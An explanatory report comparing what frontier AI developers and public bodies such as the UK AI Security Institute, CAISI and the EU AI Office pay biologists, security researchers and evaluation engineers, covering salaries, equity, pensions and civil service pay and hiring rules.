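# Salary competition between AI companies and public biodefense, cyber and AI safety institute employers

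## The employers, the jobs and the parts of a pay package

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test new models for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and several governments run similar tests. Both need biologists who know dangerous pathogens, security researchers who know how real attacks work, and engineers who can design experiments to test whether a model poses a suspected risk. Few people have these skills, and frontier developers pay them far more than public employers do, partly in shares. The public employers covered here are government departments, agencies, safety institutes and government-funded laboratories, mainly those of the UK, the US and the European Union.

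If public employers cannot fill their posts, governments may test fewer models, test them late, or rely on what the developers tell them. It is harder to tell how much pay contributes to the vacancies, because public and private jobs also differ in security clearance, political exposure, workload and access to models. Answering that question requires first establishing which employers compete for the same people and what counts as pay.

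### Four groups of employers

Frontier AI developers spread their testers across several teams. OpenAI's Preparedness team measures what new models can do and makes sure safeguards keep pace, according to the company's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, a job advert from late 2026. A separate investigations team hires red teamers, who attack the company's own models and report what they find. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team does much of this work. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, by team member Robert Heaton, listed openings in evaluation engineering, biosecurity and cyber. Developers also want biologists for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Biology & Life Sciences* sought people with at least eight years of machine learning experience and five of life-science research to make the company's models better at biology.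 A government laboratory can therefore lose a biologist to a product team as easily as to a safety team.

The AI safety institutes are the newest employers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By the end of September 2026 NIST had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the job adverts relevant to its pay all use the name CAISI. CAISSI is small, and its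 careers page, updated on September 30, 2026, listed six teams, including Chem/Bio and Cyber, none of which was hiring. The nearest EU equivalent is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Cyber and intelligence agencies wanted security researchers long before anyone tested a language model. The UK agencies are GCHQ, which handles signals intelligence, and its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre. The US agencies are the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These agencies work with the safety institutes but also compete with them for staff. AISI develops its cyber risk scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer.

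Biodefense laboratories and biosecurity nonprofits make up the last group. The British government has the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the UK Health Security Agency. The US Department of Homeland Security has the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), half of which analyzes evidence from biological crimes while the other half studies the threats themselves. Among the nonprofits, SecureBio and the think tank RAND test AI models for biological risk. People move between these employers and the other groups. RAND's 2025 job advert *AI Biosecurity Evaluations Research Scientist* lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the EU AI Office and AISI among the employers that RAND alumni have joined.

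### Three jobs that exist on both sides

The biologist finds out whether a model would help someone who wanted to cause harm with a pathogen. A model can write fluent text about virology that would be useless in a laboratory, and only someone who has done laboratory work can reliably tell. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advert for a *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* lists the tasks in order: turn a vague question about risk into a test, write the scoring rubric, arrange expert review, run the test, judge how likely the result is to be a false alarm or a false reassurance, and brief senior officials. A biologist at an AI developer does much the same work. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* shapes the questions and success criteria for biological tests, reviews the resulting reports, and runs a bounty program that rewards outside researchers for eligible findings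 about biological risk.

Few people qualify because the job combines two careers that rarely overlap. OpenAI wanted at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. AISI wanted a doctorate in virology or a related field, or equivalent experience, as well as enough knowledge of AI to debate experimental design with researchers. In its July 2025 advert, *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)*, Anthropic listed preferred experience ranging from work in high-containment laboratories to fine-tuning language models. The company acknowledged that this was "a rare combination" and told people who lacked some of it to apply anyway.

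Security clearance further narrows AISI's pool of candidates. Its virologist needs Developed Vetting, a high level of British clearance that typically requires around ten years of UK residence. A foreign postdoctoral researcher who arrived four years ago will normally not qualify, whatever salary AISI offers.

A newer version of the job involves specialized biological models, which design proteins or predict molecular structures but do not converse. The AI Security Institute wanted a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* who had trained, adapted or evaluated such models and knew enough molecular biology to judge whether a good score on a computer would mean anything in a laboratory. CAISI has advertised a similar post.

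The security researcher asks the parallel question about hacking, and much of the work is building tests. The duties in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI*, from April 2026, include building cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model can attack safely) and "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. The researcher also has to give the model the tools a human attacker would have, since a model without them will look weaker than it is. Automated tests like these are quick to run before a release, and AISI had more than 80 of them when it wrote *Our Research Agenda*. But its staff found that such tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so they added expert probing. Specialists in security and in AI work together to push the model as a skilled attacker would, and no one has yet found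 a way to do this without them.

For its *Red Team Specialist* role in cyber, OpenAI would accept candidates who were strong in either security or model evaluation, provided they were fluent in the other. CAISI was stricter in its advert for a cyber expert. It asked for experience in offensive work, such as developing exploits, and would consider only people who already held a current top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. In practice, that limits the search largely to people who have worked for the military, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors.

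The machine-learning engineer builds the software that the biologist and the security researcher depend on. It gives a model thousands of tasks, lets it use tools, records what it did and scores the result. Developers run this software while a model is still in training. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* keeps those pipelines going and helps the training teams act on the results. Among public employers, AISI has recruited for a *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, and CAISI has sought technical staff to devise new evaluations and build the infrastructure for them. The engineer needs experimental judgment as well as programming skill, because a low score may mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the test software broke. Engineers are more numerous than virologists with AI experience, but they are hard to hire because every technology company wants them, and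 experience in testing models during training is hard to get outside a developer.

CAISI advertised all three jobs under direct-hire authority, a US power to skip some steps of competitive hiring. NIST has to declare a "severe shortage of candidates" to use it. The power speeds up hiring but does not change the salary.

### Why governments want their own experts

Governments have several reasons to test AI models themselves, even though developers already do so with better-paid staff and fuller access. Developers have a conflict of interest because they earn money from releasing the models they test. Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. AISI has told applicants that its risk models draw on "expertise only available within government," above all in the national security community, and a developer's employees cannot normally see that material. Governments also want to compare models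 from different companies on the same test, and to examine models whose makers will not cooperate. CAISI was able to assess GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in the summer of 2026 because Z.ai had published the model's weights for anyone to download. Officials also need staff who can notice what is missing from a developer's report. Governments still depend on the companies, however. In the US, for example, developers submit unreleased models to CAISI voluntarily. Anthropic, for its part, has used government laboratories to help measure how much its models would aid a would-be attacker.

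### The parts of a pay package

Base salary is the fixed annual sum in the contract. An allowance is a regular addition that the employer keeps separate so that the base can stay on a standard scale. AISI pays technical staff a technical allowance that can nearly equal or exceed their base salary. A bonus depends on performance and is not guaranteed. These three make up cash pay.

Equity means shares in the company, or rights to shares. It normally vests over several years, which means the employee comes to own it in stages and loses the unvested part by leaving early. Its value rises and falls with the company's, and shares in a company that is not on a stock exchange can be difficult to sell. Public employers have no equity to give. Developers leave equity out of the salary ranges they advertise. Anthropic gives a range for base pay and adds that the total package includes equity, and OpenAI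 gives a range followed by "Offers Equity," with no figure.

The employer's pension contribution is the part of the package where public employers do better. British civil servants can join a defined-benefit scheme, which promises a retirement income set by a formula regardless of market performance, and the employer contributes 28.97% of salary. An American AI developer typically matches employee contributions to a 401(k), a personal retirement account whose investment risk the employee bears. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised a contribution of £24,624 on a package of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the whole package. By August it was telling applicants that the percentage applied only to base salary, which would have made the April contribution about £12,300.

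Job security is the hardest part of a pay package to put a monetary value on. OpenAI employs people at will, so it can dismiss them at any time, and it reserves the right to change their base pay. Public jobs are not always safer, despite their reputation. Under its cyber job advert, CAISI could impose a trial year, after which the employee loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest.

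Comparing base salaries alone can be misleading. Suppose an engineer in London has two offers, and the one from a company includes £400,000 of shares that vest evenly over four years.

| Per year | Public employer | Company | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base salary | £50,000 | £150,000 | 3.0 times as much |
| Allowance | £40,000 | none | |
| Bonus | none | £15,000 | |
| Cash pay | £90,000 | £165,000 | 1.8 times as much |
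| Employer pension contribution | £14,500 | £7,500 | |
| Equity vesting | none | £100,000 | |
| Whole package | £104,500 | £272,500 | 2.6 times as much |

Comparing base salaries alone understates the public offer as a proportion of the company's, because it leaves out the allowance. It also understates the gap in pounds, which is £100,000 for base salary and £168,000 for the whole package. The last line of the table depends on the company's share price. If the price doubles, the company's package is worth about 3.6 times the public one, and if the shares become worthless, it is worth about 1.7 times as much.

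### The outside option

Whether £90,000 in cash is a good offer depends on the person's outside option, which is economists' term for the best alternative job they could take. For a virologist, that has usually been a job at a university or a drug company. A virologist who earns, say, £45,000 on a university research contract would double their pay by taking the public job in the example. The engineer with the other offer would give up £75,000 a year in cash, as well as the shares. A single public pay scale can therefore be generous for the virologist and far too low to attract the engineer, even though they would work in the same office.

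Whether AISI's pay is attractive to security researchers depends on where they work now. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in its Offensive Security Unit in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. AISI's cyber advert that spring started at £85,000, well above the top of that range. Researchers' options also depend on where they are willing to live. In March 2026, Anthropic was hiring for its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* role only in San Francisco and required people to move before they started, so the job was not a real option for a London researcher who would not relocate.

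At AI developers, too, machine learning skill seems to raise pay more than the choice between biology and security does. OpenAI's base range for its biosafety specialist starts at $158,400, while the range for its frontier cybersecurity researcher, who must know how to train large models, starts at $380,000. Two adverts are little evidence, though, and the jobs may differ in seniority.

This makes hiring harder for public employers that want people with both skills, because a biologist who learns to train models can also compete for engineering jobs elsewhere. In August 2026 AISI advertised for a virologist and a biological-models scientist on the same pay scale, with most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. That could be a large raise for a virologist coming from a university. The biological-models post calls for hands-on machine learning, so the scientist could also work for an AI developer.

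## What frontier developers pay in salary and shares

In the US, most base salaries that frontier developers advertise for work on AI misuse are between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Employees also receive shares, which can be worth more than the salary. The salaries are easy to find because California law requires employers to publish a pay range for jobs in the state.

### Posted salaries

Many of Anthropic's openings are for specialists who decide what its models should refuse to help with, or who act against users who break the rules. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 misuse-prevention jobs at the company in July 2026, with pay in the mid to upper $200,000s. The jobs covered explosives, nuclear weapons, cybercrime and financial scams, and a spokesperson said the titles name the exact harm so that the right people apply. A typical posting is *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem &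 Explosives Harms* (2026). For a related job, *Policy Manager*, Anthropic wanted a doctorate in chemistry or a similar field and at least five to eight years of work on defense against chemical weapons or explosives.

Anthropic pays more for people who build safeguards or attack its models. Its *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026) helps build the systems that oversee what models do with biological questions. Candidates for *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) needed experience of breaking into software and getting models to ignore their rules, plus a public record such as published vulnerabilities. The company also sought a *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* (2026) for the same area of work. Its highest pay range for a misuse job with management duties was for the *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, who would help run a new team studying how the most capable models affect security.

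OpenAI divides the work differently. Its Preparedness team hired for a *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, who must ensure that the company's dangerous-capability tests are scientifically sound, and its wider safety group hired for a *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk*. OpenAI also sought a researcher to mitigate frontier risks. Its *Model Policy Manager* writes the rules for how models handle chemistry and biology that could be used for both good and harm, and its *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) covers threats involving AI agents. The head of Preparedness earns more than any of them. OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity for that job at the end of 2025, according to Kalinga TV's *$555,000 salary with equity*.

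Google DeepMind wanted a principal virologist to explain biological risks to executives and shape the company's safeguards. Its *Chemist (FTC)* job was a 12-month contract. In security, it advertised for a scientist to evaluate its models, and its *Research Scientist/Engineer, Autonomous Security, DeepMind* job offered a lower pay range. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) is a useful comparison, although it is a machine-learning job rather than a misuse job.

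London salaries are harder to find. OpenAI employs people there to track misuse of its models, in roles such as *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, but the clearest London figures are for engineers and for researchers who train models. Anthropic has advertised a research engineer post and a model-training job that requires five days a week in the office. OpenAI's London jobs include *Researcher, Training* and an engineering post in what it calls integrity.

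| Developer | Job | Posted annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry, US** | | | |
| Anthropic | Biological safety research scientist | $300,000–$320,000 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Enforcement analyst, chemicals and explosives | $245,000–$285,000 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Policy manager, chemical weapons and explosives | $245,000–$285,000 | Undated |
| OpenAI | Biosafety red teaming specialist | $158,400–$320,000 | Undated |
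| OpenAI | Model policy manager, chemical and biological risk | $207,000–$295,000 | Undated |
| OpenAI | Researcher, biological and chemical risks | $310,000–$460,000 | Undated, closed |
| OpenAI | Research lead, chemical and biological risk | $460,000 (estimate) | Undated, closed |
| Google DeepMind | Principal virologist | $307,000–$427,000 | 2026 |
| DeepMind | Chemist, 12-month contract | $166,000–$244,000 | Undated |
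| **Cyber, US** | | | |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team researcher | $320,000–$850,000 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team lead | $485,000–$690,000 | Summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, frontier cybersecurity risks | $380,000–$500,000 | Late 2026 |
| OpenAI | Security researcher, agentic AI threats | $293,000–$405,000 | May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Security and privacy evaluations scientist | $207,000–$301,000 | Undated |
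| Google DeepMind | Autonomous security scientist or engineer | $174,000–$252,000 | Undated |
| **Safeguards and preparedness, US** | | | |
| Anthropic | Red team engineer | $320,000–$405,000 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research engineer, Safeguards Labs | $350,000–$850,000 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, frontier risk mitigations | $295,000–$445,000 | Undated |
| Google DeepMind | Research scientist, loss of control | $174,000–$253,000 | June 2026 |
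| **Engineering and model training, London** | | | |
| Anthropic | Model training | £250,000–£435,000 | Undated |
| Anthropic | Research engineering | £250,000–£270,000 | Undated |
| OpenAI | Researcher, training | £170,000–£445,000 | Undated |
| OpenAI | Software engineer, integrity | $221,000–$370,000 | Undated |

Both Anthropic salary ranges for London start more than £100,000 above the upper limit of most AISI offers. The OpenAI training range is less certain because it comes from a job board's copy of the advert. The board may have put a pound sign on a dollar figure, since OpenAI's own website gives the integrity engineer's London pay in dollars.

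### What the ranges leave out

Bonuses can raise cash pay considerably. Google DeepMind's virologist has a target bonus of 30% of salary, which would bring cash pay to between about $399,000 and $555,000. The top of that range matches what OpenAI offered its head of Preparedness before equity. Google DeepMind's target for the scientist who evaluates security is lower, at 20%. OpenAI mentions bonuses for eligible employees but gives no percentage, and Anthropic tells London applicants only that their package "may include incentive compensation."

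A wide salary range also gives little idea of what a particular person will earn. Anthropic listed its cyber researcher job at $320,000 to $850,000 a year, and wanted senior candidates to set research strategy as well as run experiments. It later listed the same job title at $320,000 to $485,000. Anthropic may have split one broad job into two levels rather than cut pay, since the lead's range starts at exactly $485,000.

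Candidates might also negotiate a higher base salary, a signing bonus or a larger share grant, particularly if they have an offer from another developer. Job adverts don't include the results of these negotiations, so the advertised ranges are better evidence of what a developer expects to pay than of what its employees receive.

Cash pay for Anthropic's biologists does not seem to have risen much in the past year. In July 2025, Anthropic offered $280,000 to $340,000 for a chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) researcher. In April 2026, its range for a biological safety scientist was narrower but had the same midpoint, $310,000. The two jobs are not identical, and these figures would not show any growth in equity.

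### Do domain experts earn less than machine-learning researchers?

At OpenAI, biologists appear to earn less than machine-learning researchers. The posted base pay for the biosafety specialist, a role for a very experienced biologist, is at most $320,000. A machine-learning researcher who works on safety during a model's initial training is offered $295,000 to $445,000.

Job titles can hide this difference. Axios reported that OpenAI was hiring a researcher specializing in biological and chemical risks at $295,000 to $445,000. When OpenAI advertised what looks like the same job at a slightly higher range, it sought "exceptional research engineers" with experience in machine-learning research or a related technical field. It did not require any biology. OpenAI similarly listed a cybersecurity background as only nice to have for its frontier cyber post, so that salary range is weak evidence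 of what a security specialist without machine-learning skills could earn.

Anthropic also pays biology and chemistry specialists less than research engineers. Salaries reach at most $285,000 for its chemical weapons specialists and $320,000 for its biological safety scientist, whereas the research engineer in Safeguards Labs starts at $350,000. Security jobs can pay more. The Frontier Red Team's cyber researcher must have deep security expertise and can earn up to $850,000, the same maximum as the research engineer. But that job also requires strong programming skills and experience of research with AI agents, so the salary isn't for security expertise alone. The red team engineer's salary is a better measure of what security expertise earns because the job draws more heavily on conventional security work. It starts at $320,000, the top of the biologist's range.

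Google DeepMind is the exception. Its chemist's range is only about 4% below that of the machine-learning scientist who studies loss of control, and its virologist earns far more than either. Seniority explains at least some of this, since the virologist is a "principal" and the machine-learning job requires only two years of experience. In 2025, the company also offered $248,000 to $349,000 for a *Research Engineer, Responsibility (CBRN)*, a job that involved working with scientific experts as well as engineers.

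The claim holds for the base pay of biologists and chemists at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for security researchers in general, and DeepMind's job adverts do not support it. The most likely reason for the gap is that people who train large models have better options elsewhere, because rival developers also want to hire them. The gap in total pay could be larger or smaller than the gap in salaries, depending on who gets larger share grants.

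### How shares turn into money

Companies normally grant equity as options or restricted stock units. An option gives the employee the right to buy shares later at a price the company sets at the time of the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a free share once they meet certain conditions. An option is worthless if the share price never rises above the purchase price, but a restricted stock unit still has some value unless the shares themselves become worthless.

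When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees held options on about 1.8 billion shares at an average purchase price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At the offer price of $83, each option was worth about $80 before tax. Employees also held about a billion stock units, worth $83 each.

The employee then has to wait for the grant to vest. Under a common arrangement, nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant does, and the rest vests in monthly or quarterly installments over the next three years. Employees who leave lose any shares that haven't vested, which gives them a reason to stay. OpenAI used to make new employees work for six months before any equity vested, but it dropped that rule, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants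 Per Employee*.

Even vested shares are hard to sell while the company is private, and many private companies don't deliver stock units until they are sold or listed. Developers can let staff sell earlier through tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a fixed price. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned one in February 2026, at a valuation of at least $350 billion, to let some employees turn part of their equity into cash. The company decides when to hold a tender offer, who can take part and how much they can sell.

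A stock market listing gives shares a public price and lets employees sell them freely, usually after a wait of some months. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to take the company public, also created a special class of shares for employees other than the co-founders. Those shares carry votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, so they add nothing to employees' pay.

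Trading began on November 19. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). An employee with 10,000 shares would have lost about $143,000 on paper between the opening and the close, almost half a year's salary for the company's biological safety scientist. The closing price was still 17% above the offer price.

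### How much equity employees get

OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) reported. That is three times the top base salary for its frontier cyber researcher role. However, a few very large grants to senior researchers can substantially raise a company-wide average. There is no published figure for biologists or security staff, and their grants may be much smaller.

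At $83 a share, Anthropic employees' options and stock units were worth about $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of the company's approximately 5,300 workers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). This average is far larger than OpenAI's $1.5 million, but OpenAI's figure is for a single year, whereas Anthropic's covers equity built up over years, mostly when the company was worth much less. The Anthropic figure also doesn't subtract the price employees must pay to exercise their options, which would lower the average by about $1 million. Some of the equity had probably not vested, and some may belong to people who have left.

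Shareholdings also vary widely between employees. Hill.com, which Cameron cites, estimated that as many as 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million. If they all still work at Anthropic, they are slightly more than half the staff, so the typical employee would hold closer to $10 million than to the $43.9 million average. Hill.com estimated that 600 hold more than $100 million, while Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (2026) puts the number at 400 or more. Most of these people joined early. A virologist who joins Anthropic now will receive shares at today's price and cannot expect the gains of someone with options at $2.91.

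To keep making such grants, developers also need either cash or shareholders who will accept owning a smaller percentage of the company each time employees receive new shares. Calcalist reported that pay was adding to OpenAI's operating losses and substantially diluting its shareholders. OpenAI nevertheless told investors that it expected share-based pay to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic has cash it can use if its shares become less attractive. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

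### Four years of pay in one example

Suppose Anthropic hires a biological safety scientist at $310,000, the midpoint of the salary range it posted in April 2026, and grants $800,000 of restricted stock units, a quarter of which vest each year. The size of the grant is an assumption, because Anthropic does not publish one for this job. For simplicity, the example also assumes that the share price changes only once, soon after the grant, and leaves out tax, bonuses, pay rises and later grants.

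| Share price | Salary over four years | Shares over four years | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | $1,240,000 | $1,600,000 | $2,840,000 | $710,000 |
| Does not change | $1,240,000 | $800,000 | $2,040,000 | $510,000 |
| Falls by a quarter | $1,240,000 | $600,000 | $1,840,000 | $460,000 |

If the share price falls by a quarter, the scientist loses $200,000, only about 10% of the total package. If the scientist leaves after two years with the price unchanged, they keep $400,000 of shares and lose the other $400,000. With options to buy $800,000 of shares at the starting price instead, the scientist would gain $800,000 if the price doubled and nothing if it fell or stayed the same.

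The size of the grant matters more than any of these price changes. If the scientist instead received OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million a year, the grant would total $6 million over four years. Even if the share price fell by a quarter, the package would come to $5.74 million, about twice what the smaller grant would produce if the price doubled. The pay gap is therefore hard to measure without public figures for biologists' equity.

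A fall of a quarter is plausible. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost that much over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., as investors worried about the returns on AI spending. But chipmakers are a different business from AI developers, and Anthropic's shares rose on their first day despite the fall. A market slump would have to be much larger to close the gap with public employers' pay. In the example, the scientist would still earn $310,000 a year if the shares became worthless.

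### The 2025 bidding for researchers

The largest pay offers in AI went to a different group. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, disputed this and told employees that offers that large were for a small number of leadership jobs. The New York Times reported that summer that one 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million from Meta over four years. That is more than 120 times the total in the example above, assuming the share price in that example stays the same.

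Meta was building a team to develop more capable models, and it wanted people who had already done so elsewhere. Misuse specialists do a different job and, judging by the adverts, are offered much less. The highest base pay in the ranges above is $850,000. Some early safety employees at Anthropic may now hold shares worth $100 million, but that would be because the company grew, not because they were offered that much when they joined.

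The bidding may still have affected other employees' pay. OpenAI increased its share grants while Meta was recruiting its researchers, and in August 2025 OpenAI gave one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars. Calcalist reported that the bonuses went to members of the research and engineering teams. The biosafety red teaming specialist works on a different team, Intelligence and Investigations.

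## Pay and hiring rules at the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

AISI and the EU AI Office have no shares to offer, so they compete with developers on cash, pensions and the appeal of the work. AISI can pay its technical staff up to nearly twice the normal salary for their civil service grade. The AI Office has no equivalent arrangement and hires its AI security specialists on the same type of contract, and in the same pay group, as its lawyers.

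### AISI's pay scale

The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits technical staff at five levels. The table's 2026 figures come from its advert for a biological-models scientist, which closed on September 6, and the 2025 figures come from its *Cyber Security researcher* advert.

| Level | Base salary, 2025 | Base salary, 2026 | Technical allowance, 2026 | Total, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
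| 4 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The base salary is what someone in the same grade would earn without the allowance. The five levels have only four base salaries, which probably match the four grades just below the senior civil service. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so their pay differs only in the allowance. Anthropic's London research engineers start at £250,000, and the Level 7 allowance closes about 40% of the gap between that figure and the civil service base.

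The allowance is paid with monthly salary, and staff can spend it as they like. AISI explains this on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, because the civil service term could suggest an expense account. The allowance does not count toward the pension, so at Level 7 the employer's 28.97% contribution comes to only about 15% of cash pay.

Other departments can pay digital specialists extra under the Digital, Data and Technology (DDaT) pay framework, which ties pay to a common list of government digital jobs and skills. AISI keeps its technical posts outside the framework and tells applicants this is because the work needs deep expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. It used the same wording for the cyber researcher and the biological-models scientist, so the exemption seems to cover its technical staff in general rather than being decided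 job by job.

### Level 7 from 2023 to 2026

Base salaries on AISI's scale rose by between 8% and 12% from the 2025 advert to the 2026 one, but the totals did not change. AISI cut each allowance by exactly as much as the base had gone up. At Level 7, the only gain was in the pension:

| Level 7 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base salary | £68,770 | £74,605 | +£5,835 |
| Technical allowance | £76,230 | £70,395 | −£5,835 |
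| Cash pay | £145,000 | £145,000 | none |
| Employer pension contribution | £19,900 | £21,600 | +£1,700 |
| Cash pay and pension | £164,900 | £166,600 | +£1,700 |

Inflation more than cancels this gain. If prices rose by 3% between the two adverts, the £145,000 offered in 2026 would buy about as much as £140,800 did in 2025. Cash and pension together would be worth about 2% less than in 2025, after inflation. Senior civil servants received a 2.5% rise in April 2026, and the same rise would have taken Level 7 pay to about £148,600. These rates are for new recruits, and AISI may treat existing staff's pay differently.

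AISI's first adverts, in November 2023, offered £85,000 to £135,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. At 3% inflation a year, £135,000 then would be equivalent to about £146,400 when the 2026 advert appeared, slightly more than Level 7 pays now. The top of AISI's pay scale has therefore roughly kept up with inflation since the institute opened. The lower end is harder to compare because the first adverts may not have included junior jobs like those at Level 3.

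One of the 2023 posts, for a safeguards analysis lead, combined a base of £54,710 with an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, for a total of up to £135,000. A recruit on £135,000 in 2026 has a base of £74,605, so much more of their pay counts toward a pension. The employer's contribution has risen from a little over £14,000 to £21,600. A candidate who compares only headline salaries would miss this improvement, and a young researcher planning to stay two years may not care much about it.

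### The director's pay

AISI's leaders are on a different pay scale from its researchers and do not always earn more. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertised a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. The director leads about 200 staff jointly with a chief research officer, who handles the science while the director handles policy, national security and operations. A Level 7 researcher's £145,000 is in the upper half of the director's range, and a Level 5 researcher earns more than the advertised minimum.

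That minimum was probably out of date. The UK government's *Practitioner guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service pay framework* (2026) raised the minimum salary for directors from £100,000 to £105,000 on April 1.

The pension makes up some of the difference because a director's whole salary counts toward it. On a salary of £105,000, the government would contribute about £30,400, for a total of £135,400. This is still about £31,000 less than a Level 7 researcher's cash and pension. A director would need a salary of about £129,000 to match the researcher's package.

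Promotion rules could also limit an internal candidate's pay. A civil servant promoted to a senior grade normally gets a raise of no more than 10%, or the minimum for the new grade. If the department counted only a Level 7 researcher's base salary, the researcher would start as director on £105,000 and lose £40,000 a year in cash. If it also counted the allowance, the limit would be £159,500. Departments can make exceptions for people who take on much larger jobs, but the permanent secretary (the department's most senior official) and the head of the relevant profession must both agree.

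Approval for a director's pay depends on the amount:

| Salary offered to a director | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Up to £139,000 | The department |
| £139,000 to £162,500 | The department's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending |
| £162,500 to £174,000 | The Cabinet Office |
| Above £174,000 | The Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a government minister |

The advertised maximum of £162,500 is the most the department can offer without Cabinet Office approval. The department must get the two higher approvals before hiring starts, so AISI could not quickly raise its offer if a strong candidate asked for £180,000 at interview. Anthropic's starting salary for a London research engineer is £76,000 above the level at which a minister must approve a director's pay.

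Bonuses add little. A senior civil servant can receive up to £10,000 for a single achievement during the year, double the previous limit, and departments need the Chief Secretary's approval to give anyone more than £25,000 in total. The pivotal role allowance has no fixed maximum and looks more promising for a field like AI, but departments can use it only to keep people they already employ. They have to show that the person is likely to leave, for example because a headhunter has approached them, and pay the money in installments as the person meets agreed targets. The UK government also limits a department's total spending on these allowances to 0.5% of its senior pay bill.

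AISI's pay for a director is normal for Whitehall. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across government, as Dunton (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*. The government has made its pay exception for technical specialists and kept their managers on the standard scale. This suits scientists who want to keep doing research, but it gives well-paid researchers little financial reason to become managers.

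### Appointments by exception

Higher pay would not help much if candidates accepted other jobs while AISI was still considering them. AI companies normally take about a week from application to a new employee's first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Standard civil service competitions take far longer. In 2024, AISI asked the Commission, the regulator that enforces fair recruitment, for help.

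British law requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the regulator to exempt an appointment if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment is part of a government employment initiative that major employers have been asked to join. AISI relied on the first ground. Its department argued that the institute had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government.

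The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments can usually make temporary appointments without the Commission's approval, and the Commission audits them afterward. But they need approval in advance if the salary is at or above the minimum for a director, whatever the person's grade. That minimum is now £105,000, which is also the lowest salary at AISI's Level 5. Under the normal procedure, AISI would therefore need separate approval for each engineer it hired by exception at Level 5 or above.

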